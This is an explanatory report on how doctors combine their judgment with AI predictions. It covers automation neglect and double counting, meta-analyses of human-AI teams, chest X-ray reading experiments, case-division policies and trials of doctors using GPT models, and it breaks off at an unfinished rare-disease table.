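The formula describes the results of a doctor's decisions. To make those decisions, the doctor should use Bayes' rule, starting with the odds of disease given the image and the patient's history, then multiplying them by the *likelihood ratio* of the AI's output. This ratio is how many times as common that output is in patients with the disease as in patients without it. It has to be calculated among patients who look the same to the doctor, because the starting odds already take into account what the doctor can see.

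For someone who does this perfectly, extra information can't hurt on average, though it will in some individual cases. They change a decision only when the new information makes the change worthwhile, and they ignore the AI's output if it is useless.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use this ideal reader as a benchmark for real ones. They describe how a reader's beliefs change with a formula adapted from the economist David Grether:

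log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from the reader's own assessment)

The weights b and d both equal 1 for the ideal reader. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, and automation bias means that b is larger than d.

A reader can also choose sensible weights but use the wrong likelihood ratio. Suppose a radiologist sees a suspicious patch on an X-ray, and the AI then flags the scan because of the same patch. If the radiologist treats the flag as an independent opinion, they count the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this error *signal dependence neglect*.

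#### Automation neglect wastes information

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 40% chance of disease and will start treatment if the chance is above 50%. The AI flags the scan, and the flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. A doctor who gives the flag its full weight raises the estimate to 73% and treats. A doctor who gives it half that weight raises the estimate to 57% and also treats. A doctor who gives it a quarter of the weight raises the estimate to only 49% and doesn't treat, which is what they would have done without the AI.

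In each case, the neglectful doctor adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. So if the AI changes their decision, it changes it to the one the ideal reader would have made. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for any AI output, and however harmful missed disease is compared with false alarms, as long as the doctor gives their own assessment its full weight (d = 1). A doctor with only this fault can waste much of the AI's value, but the AI won't make their decisions worse on average.

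There is no such guarantee for automation bias, because a reader who gives the AI's prediction too much weight may treat a patient whom the ideal reader would not have treated.

#### Double counting can make a helpful AI harmful

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an infection. A hazy patch appears on the X-rays of 60 of the infected patients and 90 of the others. The doctor can see the patch, and the AI flags exactly the scans that have it.

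| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch visible, AI flags | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No patch, AI does not flag | 40 | 810 | 850 |

Before the doctor sees the X-ray, the odds of infection are 1 to 9. The patch is six times more common in infected patients (60% compared with 10%), so a doctor who sees one should raise the odds to 6 to 9, a 40% chance. The AI's flag also has a likelihood ratio of 6 across all 1,000 patients. But among the 150 patients with a patch, the AI flags everyone, infected or not, so the flag adds no information and the ideal reader's estimate stays at 40%.

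A doctor who treats the flag as independent multiplies by 6 again and arrives at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If this doctor treats patients whose chance of infection is above 50%, then without the AI they would leave all 150 untreated and be wrong about 60 of them. With the AI, they treat all 150 and are wrong about 90. The AI has added 30 errors, although the doctor's own reading was correct and the AI's flag meant just what its developer said it did. (If a missed infection is much worse than an unnecessary treatment, the doctor should have used a lower threshold from the start.)

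Automation neglect doesn't always cancel this out, even though a doctor who gives the AI little weight is misled less by it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from an experiment that professional radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI's output and 0.88 to their own assessment, in the model where radiologists treat the two as independent. With those weights, the doctor in this example still ends up just above the threshold, at 53%.

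Double counting can even move a doctor's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a scan a 30% chance of infection, in a population where 10% of patients are infected. A doctor who treats the score as independent of what they see on the scan will raise their estimate, because 30% is higher than 10%. But if the doctor can see a patch that normally gets a much higher score, 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that in 22.5% of the assessments in their data, treating the AI as independent would move the doctor's estimate in the opposite direction from the ideal.

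The two faults need different remedies. Telling doctors to trust the AI more would help those whose only fault is neglecting it, but it would make double counting worse. To avoid double counting, doctors need to know what the AI based its output on and which of its errors they are likely to share.

### What pooled experiments have found

The formula predicts that teams will often lose to the AI when the AI is the stronger partner, and that they have a better chance of complementarity when the human is. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues lets us check this against 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons, or effect sizes. Each experiment had to report the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together.

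The researchers used Hedges' g to put different tasks on one scale. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive g here means the human-AI group did better.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human-AI groups against humans alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Human-AI groups against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
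| The same, where humans were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but using the stronger of the two alone would have given better results. As predicted, the results differed depending on whether the human or the AI was stronger. Some of this difference is nearly automatic, because people who move partway towards a better AI's answers will usually score between their own level and the AI's. But this can't explain the gains when humans were stronger, since moving partway towards a worse AI would have lowered their scores. They must have been choosing between their own answers and the AI's with some skill.

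This is an indirect test, because the meta-analysis used average scores, not catch rates or false override rates. It also compared each team with the better of the human and the AI, which is slightly unfair to the team because the higher score in a small experiment is probably partly luck.

#### Objections to pooling

The most obvious problem is that the experiments were so different. Some tested doctors, others tested students or people hired online, and the number of images in a test ranged from 15 to 500. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results is not due to sampling error, was 97.7% for the comparison with the better partner. An average of −0.23 is therefore a very poor guide to what will happen in any particular clinic. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the tasks researchers choose to study may not resemble the ways people use AI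 outside the laboratory.

The type of task accounts for some of the variation. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in most diagnosis, g was −0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it was 0.19, though that estimate is based on only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, so the overall result mostly reflects those tasks. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

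A referee raised a different objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, commenting on an earlier draft that covered 25 studies. The referee argued that people insist on human involvement in high-stakes decisions because they worry about rare, serious errors, which average performance doesn't capture. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and wrote in the final paper that it may be worth including humans who reduce such errors even where the AI is more accurate on average.

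I think this objection is right as far as it goes.

In the earlier example, the doctor corrected 30 errors and changed 45 right answers to wrong ones. If the 30 were missed cancers and the 45 were unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would want the doctor involved. But the doctor could instead have prevented 30 unnecessary scans and dismissed 45 cancers that the AI had found. The objection is a reason to count each kind of error separately, but it doesn't show that human reviewers catch the serious ones.

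#### Newer evidence on language models

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the pooled experiments predate frontier language models and often used simple classifiers, so the results may not apply to people working with current systems.

A newer meta-analysis partly answers this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and found the same pattern. Human-AI groups did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

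Groups came closer to beating both the human alone and the AI alone when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the formula, because a doctor can't overrule the AI's right answers on work the doctor never reviews. But the researchers describe this finding as exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

The newer figures call for caution for two reasons. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The −0.35 is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because the rest came from experiments that didn't test the AI alone.

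Medical studies of language models have a similar gap. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians using language models outperformed clinicians without them on several diagnostic measures. The effects varied widely, and there was a substantial risk of publication bias. Because those averages only compare clinicians with and without AI, they cannot show whether the clinicians did better than the model would have alone.

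## Experiments on reading images with and without AI

Agarwal and colleagues, who described the errors of automation neglect and double counting, measured how well 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI, and how well the AI did alone, in a single experiment. They also varied whether the radiologists could see the patient's history, so we can compare the value of AI with the value of information that doctors normally have.

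### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The cases came from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, which university researchers had trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and returns a probability for each of several conditions. In their normal work, radiologists usually also have the referring doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, which can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a hazy area on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pus from pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

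Radiologists read cases under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with AI predictions, the X-ray with the history, and the X-ray with both. For each possible abnormality, they used a slider to say how likely it was, and then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers used three reading schedules, because each has a weakness that the others avoid:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. They couldn't be influenced by memories of an earlier reading, but the researchers couldn't compare a radiologist's judgments of one patient with and without AI.
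- 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. This allows the comparison, as long as two weeks is long enough to forget.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read the same 50 with it. The AI couldn't affect the unaided readings, but every assisted reading was also a second look.

About 60% of the participants had used AI tools before. Before starting, all of them read about CheXpert's past performance against radiologists, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey afterwards, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

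Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the reference standard was a panel of five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital. The researchers averaged the panel's probabilities and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with these experts. The panel had seen the patients' histories and the AI had not, which makes the test harder for the AI and may somewhat exaggerate how useful the histories are.

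### What the AI and the history changed

The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (the hazy areas described above) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI's AUC on these was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones raised the AUC to 0.88. So most radiologists would have done better by copying the AI, and combining the two well would have improved results slightly more.

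When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their estimates were no closer to the panel's answers on average, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's answers.

Radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions, which were better than their own, without improving overall because the AI helped in some cases and did harm in others, and the two roughly cancelled out. It helped when its predictions strongly indicated that a condition was absent. When its predictions were uncertain, in the middle of the range, radiologists made more wrong decisions with it than without it. AI also helped radiologists who were unsure about a case, but those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse with it.

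When the AI estimated the chance of a condition at between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although the researchers calculated that an ideal reader would have lowered them. Double counting can cause this kind of error.

### Estimating the two errors

An ideal reader can't be made worse on average by extra information, so the radiologists must have been misusing the predictions. To work out how, the researchers needed to know what an ideal reader would have concluded in each case. They estimated this from the 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without AI:

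1. They treated each radiologist's unaided probabilities, for all the conditions on the X-ray, as a summary of what that radiologist had seen.
2. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's answer from those probabilities and the AI's. Its output is the ideal reader's estimate, and the distance between this and the unaided estimate is how far the AI should have moved the radiologist.
3. They also calculated how far the AI's prediction would move someone who treated it as independent of what they had seen on the X-ray.
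4. They fitted the weights b and d to both versions, and checked which came closer to the estimates that radiologists actually gave with AI.

A radiologist might say 20% one day and 30% the next for the same X-ray. The researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to separate this noise from real differences between cases.

The version in which radiologists double count fitted much better, with a misfit score of about 3, compared with about 30 for the versions without double counting. In this version, radiologists also gave the AI far too little weight, so the typical radiologist made both errors.

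The researchers then sorted the cases by the effect double counting should have in each, and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones. Error here means the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the panel's yes-or-no answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How a reader who double counts should respond to the AI | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the right direction, and no further than the ideal reader | 25.1% | −0.095 |
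| Moves in the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

These changes add up to almost zero when weighted by their shares. If the radiologists' only mistake had been giving the AI too little weight, their error should have fallen in all three rows.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and the AI helped most in those cases. The data therefore don't fit another possible explanation, that radiologists let the AI raise their estimates but not lower them because they fear being sued for missing something.

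The double-counting explanation is less certain than the finding that AI helped in some cases and hurt in others. The researchers hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance, and it assumes that the unaided probabilities capture everything relevant that a radiologist saw. If a radiologist noticed something that affected how they used the AI but not where they put the sliders, the calculated "ideal" estimate would be wrong.

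### Which radiologists gain

The effect of AI also varied between radiologists, which the average doesn't show. About 48% of them did better with AI on the two main findings. A hospital that could identify this group in advance could give AI only to them.

Members of the same team looked for such a test in 2024, using data on 140 of the radiologists and all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. The effect of AI on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points, on a scale from 0 to 100. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit, and neither did skill. Radiologists who were better without AI were usually still better with it.

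Radiologists' skill without AI did not predict how much they improved with it once the researchers measured the two on separate sets of cases. Measuring both on the same cases had mistakenly made skill look like an excellent predictor. A radiologist who happens to read some cases badly without AI will look weak, and will also seem to improve a lot when reading the same cases again with AI.

The quality of the AI's predictions mattered more. When a prediction was within 20 points of the panel's average, it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points from that average, which was rare, it increased their error by about 17 points. So radiologists often failed to recognise even very bad predictions.

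Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a more useful predictor in the data on all 227 radiologists. It combines accuracy with *calibration*, which here means how close a radiologist's average confidence is to their accuracy. For example, a radiologist who is right 90% of the time is well calibrated if their average confidence is 91%, but not if it is 98%.

Radiologists' accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. (A radiologist counts as right on any of the 15 findings if their probability estimate is on the same side of 50% as the panel's, so this isn't comparable with the result for the two main findings.) Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a percentage point more. Among those with similar calibration, less accurate radiologists gained more.

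This makes sense, because people who know when they are likely to be wrong can better judge when to listen to someone else. But the evidence is too weak to decide who should get AI. The effects are small, and neither is statistically significant when Martin restricts the analysis to the 140 radiologists on a list supplied with the earlier study's code. The results also don't show that training radiologists to be better calibrated would make AI more useful to them.

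### Do other experiments agree?

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, compared clinicians assisted by AI with unaided clinicians and with the AI alone in six settings, covering 8,723 readings. They scored each probability p as 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. A clinician who says 80% when the condition is present scores 0.96. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows how far assistance moved the clinicians' score toward the AI's, as a share of the distance between the unaided clinicians' score and the AI's.

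| Setting | Readings | Assisted clinician minus clinician alone | Assisted clinician minus AI alone | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, four-session schedule, no history | 1,980 | +0.006 | −0.018 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, four-session schedule, with history | 1,977 | +0.002 | −0.014 | 14% |
| Chest X-ray, second-look schedule, no history | 875 | +0.019 | −0.025 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, second-look schedule, with history | 875 | +0.011 | −0.016 | 40% |
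| Melanoma, AI prediction | 1,508 | +0.084 | −0.021 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI prediction with explanation | 1,508 | +0.071 | −0.033 | 68% |

In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians without it, and lower than the AI alone. But the settings come from only two experiments, so this result has not been replicated six times. The four chest X-ray settings, which supply almost two-thirds of the readings, use Agarwal and colleagues' data from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without AI. The two melanoma settings come from a single study, which is the only new evidence in the table.

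The same is true of the research into which radiologists gain from AI. The original analysis, the 2024 study, Martin's paper and most of Khosravi and Huo's table all draw on one experiment, with one group of radiologists, one set of 324 patients and one AI system. Anything unusual about CheXpert or the expert panel would affect all four.

Clinicians using AI did better than unaided clinicians in all six settings, but only two of the four chest X-ray gains are statistically significant, and one of those comes from the schedule in which the assisted reading was always a second look. The shortfall against the AI is clearer, since it is statistically significant in every chest X-ray setting.

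In the melanoma study, clinicians gained a lot from the AI and closed most of the gap between their unaided performance and the AI's, whereas the chest radiologists closed less than half of theirs. Both groups would have scored higher by copying the AI's answers, but a hospital that could not let the AI decide alone would have a much better reason to buy the melanoma system.

#### Evidence from other data

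Chacha Chen, Chenhao Tan and colleagues (2025) found the same ordering on prostate MRI in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* Radiologists judged each scan for cancer, saw an AI prediction, and could then revise their answer. They did better with AI than without it but worse than the AI alone, because they relied on it too little.

An experiment at the Technical University of Munich, published by Lemke and colleagues in *Academic Radiology* in 2026, tested four commercial AI products on chest X-rays. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* summarizes the results. The experiment used 1,861 images from 1,200 consecutive patients, a more realistic mix than a set chosen for difficulty. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience each read the cases five times, once unaided and once with each product, with two weeks between sessions.

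None of the products consistently improved accuracy. For fluid around the lungs and for lung nodules, some radiologists became less accurate with some products because they raised more false alarms. Yet four of the five radiologists felt more confident with AI, and three were faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per case. If a department surveyed its radiologists about these products, they would probably say the products were helpful.

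The Munich result is independent of the Stanford data, and it shows that the lack of improvement isn't limited to one academic system. But five fairly junior radiologists are a small sample. The reference standard was mainly the final clinical report, supplemented by CT where available, so a reader who correctly disagreed with a mistaken report could be marked wrong. EMJ also gives no scores for the products alone, so we can't tell whether the radiologists would have done better by copying the products' answers.

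In other studies, radiologists did better than AI alone. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a multicentre study of fractures in which radiologists with AI were 97.6% accurate, compared with 92.2% and 92.7% for two AI products alone. In another study it covers, which used CT to establish the right answer, a radiologist without AI was 90% accurate and the AI was 76% accurate. If radiologists are generally better than the software at finding fractures, it isn't surprising that they also beat it when they work with it, and we can't tell from the 97.6% figure how much the AI contributed.

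Khosravi and Huo give an example from programming in which people and AI did better together than either did alone. On a benchmark designed to require collaboration, an AI coding agent working alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, programmers alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%. The agent almost never produced a complete solution alone, so the programmers had few chances to reject a correct answer or make it worse, and they could use parts of its work. A radiologist who receives a probability from a strong AI is in a very different position, so the benchmark provides little evidence about reading X-rays.

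### Dividing cases between human and AI

If radiologists waste much of the AI's information when they see it, a hospital might do better to give some cases to the AI and others to radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to do this for airspace opacity. Their system looks at the AI's prediction for a patient and picks one of three options: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. It picks the option with the lowest total cost:

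total cost = m × V + cost of the radiologist's time

V is the expected harm from wrong decisions, which depends on the option and the AI's prediction. The researchers estimated it from the experiment, counting a missed condition as 1 and a false alarm as about half that, because this weighting matched the radiologists' own recommendations. The dollar cost of a missed condition is m. A radiologist's reading costs $10, and the AI's is free.

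The best policy rarely has radiologists use the AI's predictions, because either the AI alone or the radiologist alone is usually more accurate. When the AI is confident that the condition is absent, seeing its prediction makes radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone is more accurate still. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists are more accurate than the AI, but they do better without seeing its prediction.

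If a missed condition costs less than $100, the best policy gives almost every case to the AI. If it costs a great deal, radiologists take about half the cases and read most of them without AI. The policy with the fewest costly errors also saves $4.90 per patient compared with having radiologists read every case.

A real clinic would probably save less than this. The calculation covers one condition at a time, but a radiologist reading a chest X-ray has to look for everything. If someone must open the image anyway to check for a lung nodule, letting the AI decide about airspace opacity saves little time.

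The policy also depends on the errors radiologists make in using the AI's predictions. If they used the predictions perfectly, most of the cases that now go to an unaided radiologist would go to one with AI. So the policy applies to radiologists as they behaved in this experiment, and better training could change it.

#### Separate roles

In 2025, Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, and Topol proposed dividing the work on each case as well as dividing the cases, so that the AI and the radiologist don't both judge the same thing. In one version, the AI gathers the relevant parts of the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report.

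A radiologist who receives a summary of the patient's history gets the kind of information that improved accuracy in the experiment, and doesn't have to weigh a rival diagnosis. But the experiment didn't test this proposal. An AI summary could leave out something important, and the radiologist might not notice.

The Swedish breast screening trial MASAI divided work between AI and radiologists less sharply, using an AI score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

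#### Choosing a division without explaining the errors

The radiology policy has a weakness that its designers acknowledge. In the experiment, radiologists read an ordinary mix of patients. If a hospital sent them only the cases that were difficult for the AI, they would soon realise this and might change how they read.

Agarwal and Moehring addressed this with the economist Alexander Wolitzky in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), using an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. Their method relies on a single function, V(x), which here measures success instead of harm. It is the share of cases that people get right when told that the AI puts the probability at x. Researchers can measure V(x) directly by showing people the AI's predictions and counting their correct answers. They don't need to know whether people neglect the AI, double count or stop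 trying, because V(x) already includes the effects of all three.

Suppose the AI's probabilities are accurate, and it assigns some statements a 95% chance of being true and others 60%. The AI alone would judge 95% of the first group correctly and 60% of the second. If people who see the predictions get 90% of the first group and 75% of the second right, then V(95%) is 90% and V(60%) is 75%. The best policy lets the AI decide the first group and gives people the second.

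V(x) can also show whether to hide the predictions. Suppose half of the statements left for people have a prediction of 40% and half have one of 60%. People who can't see the predictions, but know the mix, will treat each statement as having a 50% chance of being true, so their accuracy will be V(50%). If V(50%) is 74%, and V(40%) and V(60%) are both 75%, showing the predictions raises accuracy by one percentage point. If V(50%) were 77%, hiding them would be better.

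In the experiment, people gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the rest to people, along with the AI's predictions. This differs from the radiology result, where it was usually better to hide the predictions, but the practical difference is small because showing them barely improved people's accuracy. Nearly all the benefit came from letting the AI decide some cases alone.

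Two experiments with very different tasks and participants both support dividing the cases. Two researchers worked on both experiments, but the data were separate. Neither experiment tested the division in a clinic, where the AI's confidence might be misplaced. If software is confidently wrong about a case that it decides alone, no radiologist will see the case. This is a real risk, since the general-purpose models tested on *Radiology's Last Exam* often gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence. A hospital that divides its cases needs to keep checking a sample of those that no human reads.

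### Can training, feedback or better displays fix the combination?

Dividing the cases between radiologists and AI assumes that radiologists will keep making the same errors. One objection is that people can learn, and that an experiment lasting a few hours or days mostly measures how they behave with an unfamiliar tool. Agarwal and colleagues say their results are a reason to study training and longer experience.

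The evidence suggests that simple measures may not be enough. Their participants had already seen 50 examples of the AI's output and studied its track record. Some were also offered a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, but it made no significant difference. In the 2024 analysis, radiologists who had used AI tools before gained no more than those who hadn't, although they may not have been told when those tools were wrong.

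The prostate MRI researchers tested feedback more directly. After a break, they showed each radiologist three scores from the first round: the radiologist's without AI, the AI's alone, and the radiologist's with AI. The radiologists then read scans with the AI's prediction visible from the start. They followed the AI more often, but their performance did not improve significantly, and they still did worse than the AI alone. Combining the answers of several AI-assisted radiologists produced better results than the AI alone, but few hospitals can afford to have several radiologists read every scan.

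Knowing that the AI is better on average may not be what radiologists need, because it gives them a reason to defer more often but doesn't help them identify which of its predictions to reject.

Explanations are meant to help with this by showing what the prediction is based on. But in the melanoma study, clinicians who saw an explanation gained slightly less than those who saw only the prediction. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the result agrees with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference.

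Radiologists do change how they respond to AI after long experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully, so the drop can't show that they had become better at using it.

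None of these studies trained radiologists to avoid double counting. A course to teach this might show them pairs of X-rays with the same AI prediction, based in one on a shadow they had already noticed and in the other on something they had missed. They would have to learn to change their estimate only for the second. This would be harder to teach than a general rule about trusting AI more or less, but it would address the error that best explains why a good AI failed to help.

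## Randomised studies of doctors using language models

A doctor who consults a language model decides what to ask, gets a written answer, and can question it, whereas a radiologist who uses image-reading software usually gets a mark or a probability. In the exam-style experiments that Riedl and Weidmann analyzed, people chatting with a model did better than either the person or the model would have done alone. Several trials have tested whether doctors get the same benefit on medical cases.

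### The first trial with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 US doctors, most of them in internal medicine. In late 2023, the researchers randomly chose half the doctors to use GPT-4, through ChatGPT Plus, alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only their usual resources. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases.

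The cases described real patients, with the history, examination and laboratory results available at the first assessment. They came from an unpublished set of 105, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. The researchers avoided cases with an obvious answer and replaced some telltale terms with plain descriptions, such as "purple, red, lacy rash" for livedo reticularis.

Doctors had to list three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, pick the most likely, and propose up to three next steps. Graders marked each answer out of 19 points without knowing which group it came from. The list of possible diagnoses and the evidence were worth 15 points, and the final diagnosis and next steps only four.

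Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it 74%. GPT-4 alone, run three times on each case, scored 92%.

GPT-4 may have helped the doctors modestly, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. The size of the model's lead is also uncertain, because it rests on six cases. The interval for its lead over the doctors who had only their usual resources runs from 2 to 30 points.

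The 92% can also be criticised because the researchers revised the model's prompt over several rounds, following published advice on prompting. The doctors had no training in prompting, and nine of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used it at most once before the trial. The comparison was therefore partly between skilled and novice users of the same model. Goh and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, and propose either training doctors in prompting or building a good prompt into hospital software.

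Some of GPT-4's lead may also reflect how fully it filled in the form, since blank answers earned no points and doctors spent about nine minutes on each case.

Goh's group then ran a trial on decisions about patient care, which often have no single right answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes how 92 doctors worked on five cases with or without GPT-4. Bokov and colleagues report that the doctors with GPT-4 scored higher this time, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

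### The AI as first or second opinion

If poor prompting was the problem, a system that does the prompting for the doctor should help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 doctors in the winter of 2024–25, using the same six cases and scoring. They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to analyze the case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, point out where the two disagreed, and criticize both. The doctors only had to paste in the text.

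One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using their usual resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise those answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's summary gives 90% for the AI alone, which is close to its median of 89.5%.)

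Both ways of using the AI were significantly better than usual resources. But the 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, so that group's improvement includes any gain the doctors would have made from a second look without AI. The first-opinion result doesn't have this problem because it compares different doctors.

Neither group scored significantly worse than the AI alone, but this is weak evidence that they matched it. The AI's score is based on only 30 answers, and the researchers planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference between the groups, so the trial could easily have missed a real shortfall of two to five points.

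Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the system's design rather than a better model, because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But about 39% of their doctors used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in Goh's trial, which could also explain the improvement. To separate the two explanations, a trial would have to randomly assign similar doctors to the ordinary chatbot or the customised one.

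Even so, the trial is a reason to doubt the broader conclusion of Sánchez's (2026) review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, that AI had not improved doctors' open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Goh's trial was the only randomised one behind that conclusion.

Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. When the AI's opinion came second, it lowered this part of the score in 8% of cases and raised it in 36%.

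### Good advice that doctors leave out

Newer and stronger models have not removed the shortfall. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists about their patients. The 2026 version includes a randomised study of 101 US doctors in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine.

Each doctor wrote management plans for six cases. They could not use AI for two, could chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use any tool, including AI, for the last two. The researchers scored the resulting 606 plans by how much harm their errors could do.

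For each case, specialists and other doctors had rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. An action rated 7 or above belongs in the plan, and one rated 3 or below does not. Ratings further from the middle mean that the error would be more harmful. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. The score is a severity-weighted version of the F1 score used in *CheXNet*, and combines two measures:

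- Precision is the weighted share of the plan's actions that the experts considered appropriate.
- Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the plan included.

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has four appropriate actions. Leaving out the first could cause severe harm, the second moderate harm, and either of the others mild harm, so the weights add up to 34. Two doctors each recommend three of the four and nothing inappropriate, so both have a precision of 100%. The doctor who leaves out the second action has a recall of 26/34 and scores 87%. The doctor who leaves out the first has a recall of 10/34 and scores 45%.

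Doctors scored significantly higher with access to AI, whether GPT-5.4 or tools of their own choice, but still lower than leading models working alone. Some never used the AI they were offered. Those who did scored higher, but they may have been better doctors or had easier cases.

The chat transcripts help explain the shortfall. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctor then left out of the plan. Doctors sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did not score higher.

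Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's advice in those conversations. The doctors and the model must therefore have left out different things.

This kind of complementarity is easier to achieve than the kind a radiologist needs. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI about whether a scan shows cancer has to choose one answer. A management plan is a list, so a doctor can add the model's suggestions without giving up any of their own, and this calculation didn't require the doctor to recognise which suggestions were good.

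Adding everything may work less well in a clinic. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, so longer plans tended to help, and the ratings ignored the cost of extra tests and appointments. The software that graded the plans also counted an action as missing if the doctor had only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without writing them down. Doctors may have taken for granted some of the advice they seemed to ignore.

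#### Rare diseases

In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap. Their system combines the answers of several language models to recognise and diagnose rare diseases, plan treatment and predict patients' outcomes. They tested it with 23 doctors from 10 hospitals on 1,287 past cases, 371 of them rare diseases. A rare disease case counted as a success only if every step was right, from suspecting a rare disease at the first visit to predicting the outcome.

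| | Rare diseases suspected at the first visit | Rare cases right at every step |
|---|---|---|
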